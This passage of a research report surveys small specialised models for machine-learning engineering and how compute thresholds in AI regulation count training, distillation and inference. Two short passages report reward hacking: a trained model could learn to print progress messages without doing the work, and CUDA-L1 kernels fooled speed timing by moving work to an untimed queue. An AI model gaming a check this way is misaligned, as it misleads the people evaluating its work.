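Failed programs were also difficult to score. A program that crashes while loading the data and one that saves its predictions in the wrong place both produce no score, although the second is nearly right. A separate, unchanging copy of the model therefore adds print statements to each program to show how far it got. A failed program receives −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completed, so one that crashes after importing its libraries, loading the data, building a predictor and training it receives −9.6. A working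 program receives its real score, usually between −1 and 1. The copy has to be separate because the model in training could otherwise learn to print the messages without doing the work.

After training, the small model did 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, running in the AIDE scaffold. Its error on leaf classification was 0.124, against 0.436 for Claude, but it scored 0.527 on matching phrases in patents, against Claude's 0.805. The paper reports that the small model had the best score of all the models compared on eight tasks, but its results table shows only seven.

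The comparison gave the small model two advantages. It trained over many rounds with its grade on the test data as the reward, whereas the prompted models had to rely on their own checks. Its final score on each task was also the best of 128 programs, chosen by the same grade.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained a separate model for each of the 12 tasks and did not test any of them on another task. The result therefore does not show that a small model can learn machine-learning engineering as a general skill. They leave training a single model on many tasks to future research. Their method could still help a company that wants the best possible score on one problem, such as making a particular kernel faster.

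### Learning skills that carry over

In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on only nine tasks and tested it on new ones. The model first learned to imitate an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, which followed a deliberately varied set of ideas. It then learned by reinforcement, taking a single action on a half-finished project each time rather than carrying out a whole project, which could take hours.

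A successful edit earned a reward equal to the change in score divided by the gap between the project's starting score and the best human score. For example, if a project started at 70% accuracy and the best human reached 90%, an edit that raised accuracy from 80% to 82% would earn 0.1. An action that did not change the code earned 0, and an error earned −1.

ML-Agent outperformed an agent built on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, across three tasks from its training and ten new ones. Liu and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of agents built on GPT-5. These results are much better evidence of a general skill than 12 separate models provide, although 13 tasks is a small test.

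Later work focused on giving the models more practice. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta found in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) that most of the delay came from the size of the datasets. They used language models to turn 60 existing tasks into 848 invented ones, each with only 50 to 200 examples. A task about photographs of animals might become one about damaged roads. The average program then ran in 14 seconds instead of 196, so the model could make many more attempts.

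They trained three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, on these tasks. On the 22 tasks of MLE-Bench Lite, none of which they had used for training, the 30-billion-parameter model won six medals, up from three before training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, won seven. The gap was wider on the 62 tasks of another benchmark, MLE-Dojo, where the 30-billion-parameter model scored 38.6 on a measure of how it ranked against human competitors, up from 29.1, and Claude scored 54.1.

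The gains from training did not always carry over to other scaffolds. When Zhou and colleagues ran the 30-billion-parameter model in the AIDE scaffold, it won no more medals on MLE-Bench Lite than before training. A version trained only to imitate Claude's solutions to the original 60 tasks produced valid submissions on 18% of MLE-Dojo tasks, down from 71% before training, while reinforcement learning raised the figure to 84%. A specialist trained by imitation may learn behaviour specific to one scaffold and fail in another.

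Imitation can still help when the examples are more varied. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 invent research tasks on 1,000 topics and kept the 555 that ran properly. GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, and three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned from about 17,000 of the best attempts. The models' scores rose by 6% to 9% on MLGym, a benchmark of tasks in which an agent has to improve a working solution. On MLAgentBench, which uses different code and scoring, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.13 to 0.42 on a normalised scale, though its results varied a lot between runs.

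Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model that narrowly beat Nvidia's Nemotron, an open model with 120 billion parameters. On MLE-Dojo tasks that it had not trained on, the small model's average position was the 21.6th percentile of the human leaderboard, against 20.5 for Nemotron and 9.6 for the same small model before training. Training more than doubled its average percentile, but most human competitors still did better. The study did not compare it with any closed frontier model.

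### Specialists against frontier models

Two studies from the second half of 2026 make that comparison on MLE-Bench Lite. Both start from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model from April 2026 with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active.

*Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to draft a program, improve one, fix a bug, or combine two programs. A separate search program selects the next task and which earlier programs to use. It sometimes passes over the highest-scoring program because a weaker one may contain a new approach worth developing.

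With the same search program, training raised the share of tasks on which the model won a medal from 39.4% to 60.6%. An enhanced search, which adds general lessons from other competitions and runs attempts in parallel, raised it to 71.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals on 72.7% of the tasks using Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for general programming, and Claude Opus 4.8 won medals on 63.6% using Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code.

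The specialist model and GPT-5.6 Sol had different scaffolds, so their scores don't quite show that the specialist is as good. The enhanced search also helped general models. GLM-5.2, a large open model, rose from 59.1% in Claude Code to 66.7% with the enhanced search, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have improved too. The fairest reading is that about 21 points of the specialist's improvement came from training and about 11 from the enhanced search.

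In October, *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested its specialist and several frontier models in the same scaffold. Each model had 12 hours per task and one Nvidia H200 chip, and chose what to try next. The table gives the share of tasks on which each won a medal. In the last column, the GPT models used Codex and the others used Claude Code.

| Model | Du and colleagues' scaffold | General programming scaffold |
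|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before specialised training | 37.9% | 42.4% |
| MLExpert, after specialised training | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a small specialist can keep up with much larger general models. In the shared scaffold, the specialist was one task behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and it kept most of its advantage over the untrained model when it moved to Claude Code. However, it won gold on only 50% of tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64% for Kimi-K3. The comparison also leaves out the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, the strongest public models by December 2026.

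Du and colleagues trained MLExpert in three stages. General practice with code and tools raised its medal rate from 37.9% to 47.0%. Next, the model imitated 636 runs by two larger models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, on competition and scientific tasks. If a run got clearly worse after its best submission, they removed the later part so that the model would not learn from the decline. Training on these runs raised the medal rate to 62.1%.

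Reinforcement learning brought the model to 72.7%. The reward came after each experiment rather than at the end of the run, and applied to every decision since the previous experiment. A crash earned −1, a valid result below the medals −0.4, a bronze or silver 1 and a gold 2, with a small adjustment for getting better or worse. The timing of the reward mattered, as two standard methods that rewarded only the whole run left the model slightly worse than imitation alone, at 56.1% and 60.6%.

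So much of the specialist's ability comes from larger models. Whether their compute should count towards its own is a separate question from whether it has the skill. But a company without access to a strong teacher model might not be able to repeat the result.

Another reason for caution is that the competitions are old. People have published solutions to many Kaggle competitions, and the pre-training data for Qwen, GPT and the others may have included some of these solutions. Both research teams removed overlapping competitions from their own training data, but could not remove anything the original model had already learned from them. All the medal rates could therefore overstate how well these models would do on a new problem, though this would not explain why the specialist does so much better than the model it started from.

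A specialist's lead may also be brief. In Zhou and colleagues' main test, the 30-billion-parameter specialist won medals on 27.3% of these tasks. A few months later, Du and colleagues measured 37.9% for a model of about the same size with no specialised training, though in a different scaffold that allowed many more steps. A company would probably have to retrain its specialist whenever a much better starting model appeared.

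### Research beyond Kaggle

Winning a Kaggle medal is quite different from improving a language model, because the competition supplies the data, the goal and the scoring method, and the model built for it is usually small. Several of the same studies therefore also tested their specialised models on other research tasks.

NatureBench Lite has ten tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals, in which a model tries to match or beat the published result. MLExpert matched it on seven tasks, up from four before training, and beat it by more than 10% on five, up from none. GPT-5.5 matched it on all ten but beat it by that margin on only four, while Kimi-K3 matched it on nine and beat it by that margin on seven. MLExpert was trained on tasks built in a similar way from 164 other papers, so the benchmark gave it new problems in a familiar format.

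The model in *Frontis-MA1* improved less on the same ten tasks. Training raised the number of published results it matched from five to seven, and the number it beat by more than 10% from two to three. Claude Opus 4.7 matched all ten and beat seven.

In a task closer to AI research, Du and colleagues also asked MLExpert to design a scaffold that would make GPT-4.1-nano, a small general model, better at problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On problems from years not used in the design, GPT-4.1-nano solved 20.0% with its original scaffold, 23.3% with one designed by the untrained Qwen model, and 43.7% with MLExpert's. It solved 40.0% with Kimi-K3's scaffold and 48.1% with GLM-5.3's.

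MLExpert's scaffold used about eight calls to GPT-4.1-nano per problem instead of one, so some of the improvement came from extra inference. But extra calls alone would not have been enough, because asking five times and taking the most common answer gave only 24.8%.

Cai and colleagues ran the test closest to the example model's job. They gave their specialists the training script of a small language model and asked them to find settings that lowered its prediction error. The specialists did about 5% better than the baselines and usually found an improvement on their first attempt. Choosing good settings is a routine part of AI research, and developers had automatic methods for it long before language models.

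Improving the methods themselves is harder. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can improve one component of a machine-learning method in each of 12 areas. The best human methods average 42.6 on its scale. Claude Opus 4.6, working as an agent, averages 36.0, and GPT-5.4 averages 27.8. Claude did better than the human methods in robotics and optimisation but worse on language models, where it scored 35.0 and the human methods scored 43.7.

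Du and colleagues tested MLExpert on 12 tasks from a smaller version of this benchmark. Its average reward was 0.425, compared with 0.322 for the model it started from, and it beat that model on ten tasks, including one about a method for generating text. Training on Kaggle competitions therefore helped with some research on algorithms, but the test did not include a frontier model, and the scores are not on the same scale as Claude's.

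### Chip code and algorithm search

Writing kernels should suit a specialised model well, because software can score the results. In May 2025 the AI company Cognition released Kevin-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write kernels by reinforcement learning. Cognition trained and tested it on KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing faster versions of operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. On average, its kernels ran at 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, compared with 0.53 times for the model it started from and 0.78 times for OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model of the time. However, PyTorch's ordinary speed is a low bar for a company whose engineers already write their own kernels.

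Measuring kernel speed has proved surprisingly hard. The CUDA-L1 paper, which describes another kernel-writing model, first reported an average speed-up of 17.7 times on KernelBench, later revised to 3.12, with a median of 1.42. It also reported that reinforcement learning had produced some kernels that exploited the timing by moving work to a separate queue on the chip that the timer did not cover, so they looked much faster than they were. CUDA-L1 started from DeepSeek-V3, a very large general model, so its results provide little evidence about small models.

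A developer can also train a model on a single problem while searching for its solution, a method called test-time training. *Frontis-MA1* cites two examples, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover. In both, the model proposes programs, software scores them, and the model's parameters change in response, so later proposals should be better. This resembles Yang, He-Yueya and Liang's method, but training on the test problem is acceptable here because the aim is only to solve that problem.

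ThetaEvolve used an open model with 8 billion parameters to find a slightly better way of packing circles into a square than Google DeepMind's search system AlphaEvolve had found. TTT-Discover used a larger open model, with about 120 billion parameters, and its results included GPU kernels faster than the best human entries in a public competition. A small model can therefore produce a first-rate answer to a well-defined problem, though someone still has to choose the problem and write the software that scores the answers.

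AlphaEvolve does not change the parameters of its Gemini models during the search. This kind of narrow work can be valuable to a large developer. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made an important kernel 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

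At Google's scale, savings of that size are worth a lot of money, but a 1% shorter training run would hardly change when the next model arrives. The savings also came from a scaffold around large general models. ThetaEvolve's circle-packing result makes it plausible that a small specialised model could find similar improvements, though packing circles is a much simpler problem than running a data centre.

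### Predicting which ideas will work

Choosing what to try is one of the most valuable parts of research, because experiments are expensive and most ideas fail. A small model that could predict the results would save a company a lot of computing.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues tested a limited form of this skill while looking for a cheaper way to train their agents. Running every program took most of the computing time. They therefore asked an untrained copy of the same small model to read each program and predict its score, and used the prediction as the reward. They describe the prediction as:

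predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Bias in the copy's predictions doesn't average out over many predictions the way noise does. If the copy always overrates complicated programs, for example, the agent will learn to write complicated programs. The paper proves that bias can keep the agent from reaching the best possible performance, however long it trains.

To correct for this, the researchers actually ran about a tenth of the groups of programs. They used the results to work out what score each prediction implied, and gave the real results more weight when the predictions became less reliable.

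On MLE-Dojo, training on predictions alone raised the 9-billion model from percentile 9.6 to 16.1. Training on real runs raised it to 18.8, and training on the corrected mixture raised it to 21.6. The mixture took 349 GPU-hours, less than a third of the 1,174 that the real runs took. So a small model's predictions can be good enough to replace most of the experiments in this kind of training. But the small model was judging finished programs for Kaggle-style tasks, where one approach is often fairly obviously better than another, while a research team has to judge an idea before anyone has written the code.

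In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from research papers would do better on a set of benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding related work. It was right 77% of the time, while frontier models without the specialised training did no better than chance. On questions about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. GPT-4.1 is not a small model, but the result suggests that specialised training can improve a model's judgement about research ideas as well as its coding. It is less clear that this training would help with unusual ideas, since the training data came from ideas that researchers had already thought worth testing and publishing.

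Most of the small specialised models were not directly trained to find or choose research ideas. *Frontis-MA1* based its rewards on how well programs scored, and acknowledges that its system is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Cai and colleagues likewise say that their models learned to carry out and refine experiments, and that the training did not target exploration or novelty.

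### Evidence for each stage of research

There is good evidence that small specialised models can write code and run experiments when software can score the result within a few hours. Several teams have trained small models that do this on unfamiliar tasks, and the best of them come close to frontier models from earlier in 2026. Many experiments in a company's research can be scored this way, including tests of data mixtures or training settings on very small language models. None of these studies tests a small specialised model on experiments that run for weeks across thousands of chips, where a mistake costs much more and there are few chances to try again.

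The evidence for kernels is promising but weaker. Specialised models have beaten general models on benchmarks, but the best-known speed-ups shrank after closer checking, and a kernel that runs faster on a benchmark may not speed up a real training run.

The evidence that small models can come up with good ideas or choose between them is only weak. They can pick a better type of predictor for a dataset, which is a modest kind of idea. These studies don't test whether they can propose a new way to train a language model, a kind of work that is difficult even for frontier models.

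There is the least evidence on how well specialised models interpret results. MLExpert can discard a score inflated by a flaw in the experiment, and it chooses which program to submit without seeing the test answers. Those abilities are useful, but none of the tests covered here measured whether a specialised model can explain why an experiment failed or judge whether a small gain will hold in a much larger model.

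The premise therefore holds for part of the example model's job. But the small specialists in these studies all began as general language models, which had learned from a broad range of text before their developers added research skill. The example model's pre-training used only code, scientific papers and experiment logs, and nobody has shown that a model can become a good researcher that way. A company that wanted a research specialist in late 2026 would have better evidence for starting with a small general model and training it further.

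## How much training compute such a model needs, and what is counted

The small specialist models that did well in tests all began as general language models. Whether such a model falls below a legal threshold therefore depends mainly on how much compute it took to train the starting model and on what else counts toward the total.

### Training compute for real models

Few developers publish a compute total, but many publish the two numbers used in the standard formula, active parameters and training tokens. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the base for most of the specialists, reported about 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. The smallest open model that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes has 0.88 billion active parameters and was trained on about 5.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to Trilogy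 AI's *The Gap Closes Again*.

Two figures in the table are outside estimates by Epoch AI. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10^26 FLOP.

The figure for A.X K2, a South Korean model, comes from its hardware. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 peaks at roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at 40% of the peak the run would take:

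512 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 70 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 | None |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 18 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
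| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| The example model | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | – | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 36 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 37 billion | – | 4 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
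| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | – | – | over 10^26 | 10^26 |

Several of the specialists started from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models in the table, all of which took well under 10^25 FLOP to train. The two strongest specialists started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters. That model would have to train on more than 550 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, as with Qwen3, would take 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

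The specialised training adds very little compute. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to three days per task on eight A100 chips. At the chips' peak speed, that is at most 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP per task, or 0.2% of the compute used to train the starting model.

So the second premise, that a useful specialist can be below the thresholds, holds for these models. They are far below, even when the starting model's training compute is counted. But they do only part of the example model's job. A specialist that could do all of it might need a stronger starting model, and some strong open models are much closer to the European threshold.

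The formula puts DeepSeek V4-Pro's training compute 3% below the 10^25 threshold. A detailed count can come out about 6% above the formula, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B, which would put V4-Pro at 1.03 × 10^25 before any post-training. The model could be on either side of the threshold, and the difference doesn't indicate how capable it is.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It has about 104 billion active parameters, but the company has not disclosed how many tokens it was trained on, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. It would reach 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, fewer than V4-Pro used, and 10^26 only after 160 trillion.

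### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted on X that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took much less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov quotes McCandlish as saying that the models below 10^26 FLOP include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". backslashN adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

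Four days earlier, David Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, though EconoTimes does not report how he got that figure. Both statements can be true, because "most" allows for one or more larger Claude models, and other companies may train on a larger scale than Anthropic does. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that most of the earlier Opus models used less.

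Neither Sacks nor McCandlish gave a total for any particular model, so it is unclear which Claude models are below the line, how far below it they are, and whether any are also below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in Europe. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still be well above the European threshold.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for the compute threshold in the United States. Under SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a general model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models had crossed the threshold, but a company whose models were all just below it would not be. That company could use an ordinary general model for research without taking on a frontier developer's duties, so it would not need a narrow research model to avoid them.

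McCandlish similarly concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. McCandlish also blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. That explanation holds only if OpenAI's models were below the threshold, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other developers' training figures. Either way, California's narrow definition of a reportable incident would have been an obstacle to covering the break-in.

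Anthropic has an interest here, since it has asked for a threshold of 10^25. But McCandlish expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage.

Nesov's guesses show how hard it is to estimate these totals from outside. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations, and cut that estimate after the announcement. One difficulty is numerical precision, because chips can do more operations a second when each number has fewer digits. They typically do twice as many at 8 bits as at 16, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. An outsider who knew how many Rubin chips a company had used, and for how long, but not the precision, could still be wrong by a factor of four.

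Forecasts of how many models a compute threshold would cover depend on such estimates. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80. If other developers also use less compute than outsiders assume, the actual number could be near the bottom of that range.

### Whose computation counts

Each total in the table covers one model. But a model's abilities may depend on computation that someone else ran, and it is not obvious how much of that a regulator should count.

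Distillation is the hardest case. Epoch AI describes what happened when DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table shows each model's scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of difficult science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
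| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller students kept most of the teacher's skill on MATH but lost much more on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and by much more if the developer wants only a narrow ability. But it would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. If research depends on narrow skills, the larger saving applies to a specialized research model.

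Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. By the usual formulas, generating them and then training the 32-billion-parameter student on them takes:

2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Together, that is about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train either model beforehand. The student's starting model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the teacher took about 4 × 10^24. The student's total is therefore about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the teacher's training and 7.5 × 10^24 with it.

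The EU leaves out the teacher's training compute, and there are good reasons to do so. Thousands of developers can distill the same model, and counting its training again for each student would make a small fine-tuned model look like a huge project. A student's developer may also not know how much compute the teacher took. The reason to include it is that the usual argument begins by linking training compute to ability, and a distilled model's ability depends on the teacher's training, so regulators can't judge well from the student's own total how capable it might be.

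Whether the second premise holds could depend on whether the training compute of teacher models is counted. MLExpert, the strongest specialist, learned from runs by GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max. Its starting model probably took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, and under the current rules MLExpert is far below the European threshold. But if either teacher took more than 10^25 FLOP, a rule that counted the teachers' compute would put MLExpert above the threshold too.

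Synthetic data raises a smaller version of the same problem. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its interactions with Claude. MiniMax could not calculate the compute used to generate them without knowing the size of the Claude model. If that model had 200 billion active parameters, generating the tokens would have taken 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the uncertainty would hardly matter near a threshold. The compute matters more when a developer generates trillions of tokens with its own large model, but that developer has the information needed to count it.

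A model's training-compute total also leaves out most of the experiments that led to it. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines the spending of MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, after an earlier estimate for OpenAI. A company may have tried hundreds of recipes before it found one that could produce the example model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A competitor that learned the recipe could skip those experiments, so the final run's total is a better guide to the compute needed to copy a model than to the compute needed to invent it.

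### What post-training adds

Most laws count post-training compute, but an operation in post-training can have a very different effect from one in pre-training. DeepSeek-R1 began as DeepSeek-V3, and the training-compute estimates for the two models in the first table differ by only about 20%. That extra compute turned an ordinary language model into one of the best reasoning models of early 2025.

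Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

This also limits the main alternative measure developers have discussed. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, to help set common limits on AI progress. Loss reveals changes that compute might miss. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A company could get such a result from larger training runs, better methods or both.

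Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could greatly improve a research model with reinforcement learning without changing its pre-training loss, but the model's total training compute would at least go up.

### Computation after training

The compute a developer spends on inference, or running the model, is a larger omission. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU's AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110, and an emerging British code of practice. All three use training compute or something comparable, and none attaches a duty to inference compute. SB 53, which the survey does not cover, also counts only training and later modifications.

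A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Suppose the example model writes 50,000 tokens in each attempt at a research problem. One attempt takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP, and 128 attempts take 3.8 × 10^17. If software can reliably pick out the best attempt, the model will probably do much better with 128 attempts, but its training compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP in either case.

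It is less certain how far extra inference can make up for less training. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that uses much more inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the trade-off must vary by task. Extra attempts help most when answers are easy to check, as with kernels, and least when nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one.

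The compute used to run a model also has no natural total. A developer can add up the operations used in training because training ends, but a company may run a model for years, and the sum for a popular chatbot would mostly reflect its number of users. A regulator interested in capability would want to know the compute used on each problem, while one interested in the pace of research would want the total a company uses for research across all its models.

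Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. These may still not work as regulation, because Ansari rates them as ready only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited ability to evade controls. In the example, the same company develops, runs and uses the model, so a regulator would depend heavily on its cooperation. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, since a second assessor checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

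### Falling prices and falling compute

AI has become cheaper very quickly, but its price is a different measure from its training compute. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) reports that in January 2025, o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Within 18 months, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, which *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026) describes as a drop in spending on inference.

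These are the costs of running a finished model. They also fall when chips get cheaper or competition reduces profit margins, neither of which changes the number of operations in a training run. Developers can even use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model on much more text.

To better estimate the underlying efficiency gains, *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at open models, where competition should distort prices less, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports the result as an improvement of about threefold a year and cites two similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025.

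The agreement between these estimates may be misleading. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by a factor of ten or more. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for an even higher rate, though a reply calls this an overestimate.

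Many of the gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI. Others come from mundane changes, such as a more efficient tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer can put several words in one token. The model's training data came to 12.5 trillion tokens, but would have come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers the developers compared. Since compute rises with the number of tokens, the tokenizer reduces the compute needed to train on the same text by at least a sixth.

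Small models may not benefit from algorithmic progress as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured progress came from changes that help more as training compute grows, especially the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but four times as efficient at 10^25. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. MIT FutureTech's *[Linkpost] On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another.

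### How long a fixed line keeps its meaning

Suppose that in December 2026 a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training compute to run most of a machine-learning research project without help. Suppose also that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year, a rate close to the lower estimates, and that the European threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP.

| Date | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
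| December 2026 | 10^25 FLOP |
| December 2027 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| December 2028 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| December 2029 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

The example model took a fifth of 10^25 FLOP. The time until a model of that size could have the ability is:

log(5) / log(3) ≈ 1.5 years

By mid-2028, a company could therefore train such a model without triggering the presumption of systemic risk. If the ability initially took 10^26 FLOP, the wait would be about three and a half years. At a tenfold annual rate, the two waits would be about 8 and 20 months.

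The Commission would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same ability, but most of the pressure has been to raise it. Raising it makes sense if society learns to cope with an ability after a year or two. It makes less sense for research ability, because a model that can do research remains useful to its developer after larger models surpass it.

The dates assume that the same rate applies to models of all sizes and kinds. If most new methods help only the largest training runs, a small research model would take longer to catch up. Specialised data or a strong teacher model could bring the date forward. For a narrow ability, the saving in compute might be large from the start. Nobody has measured how these effects combine for a model trained to do research.

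## How far a narrow tool would speed up AI research

Developers have trained small specialised models that write code and run experiments well, using far less compute than the legal thresholds. The argument's third premise is that such a model would speed up AI R&D enough to matter. Whether it would depends mostly on the work the model doesn't do and on whether the company has enough chips to test what the model produces.

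### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose coding takes up 30% of a research project and a tool makes it ten times faster. The other 70% takes as long as before and the coding shrinks to 3%, so the project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37

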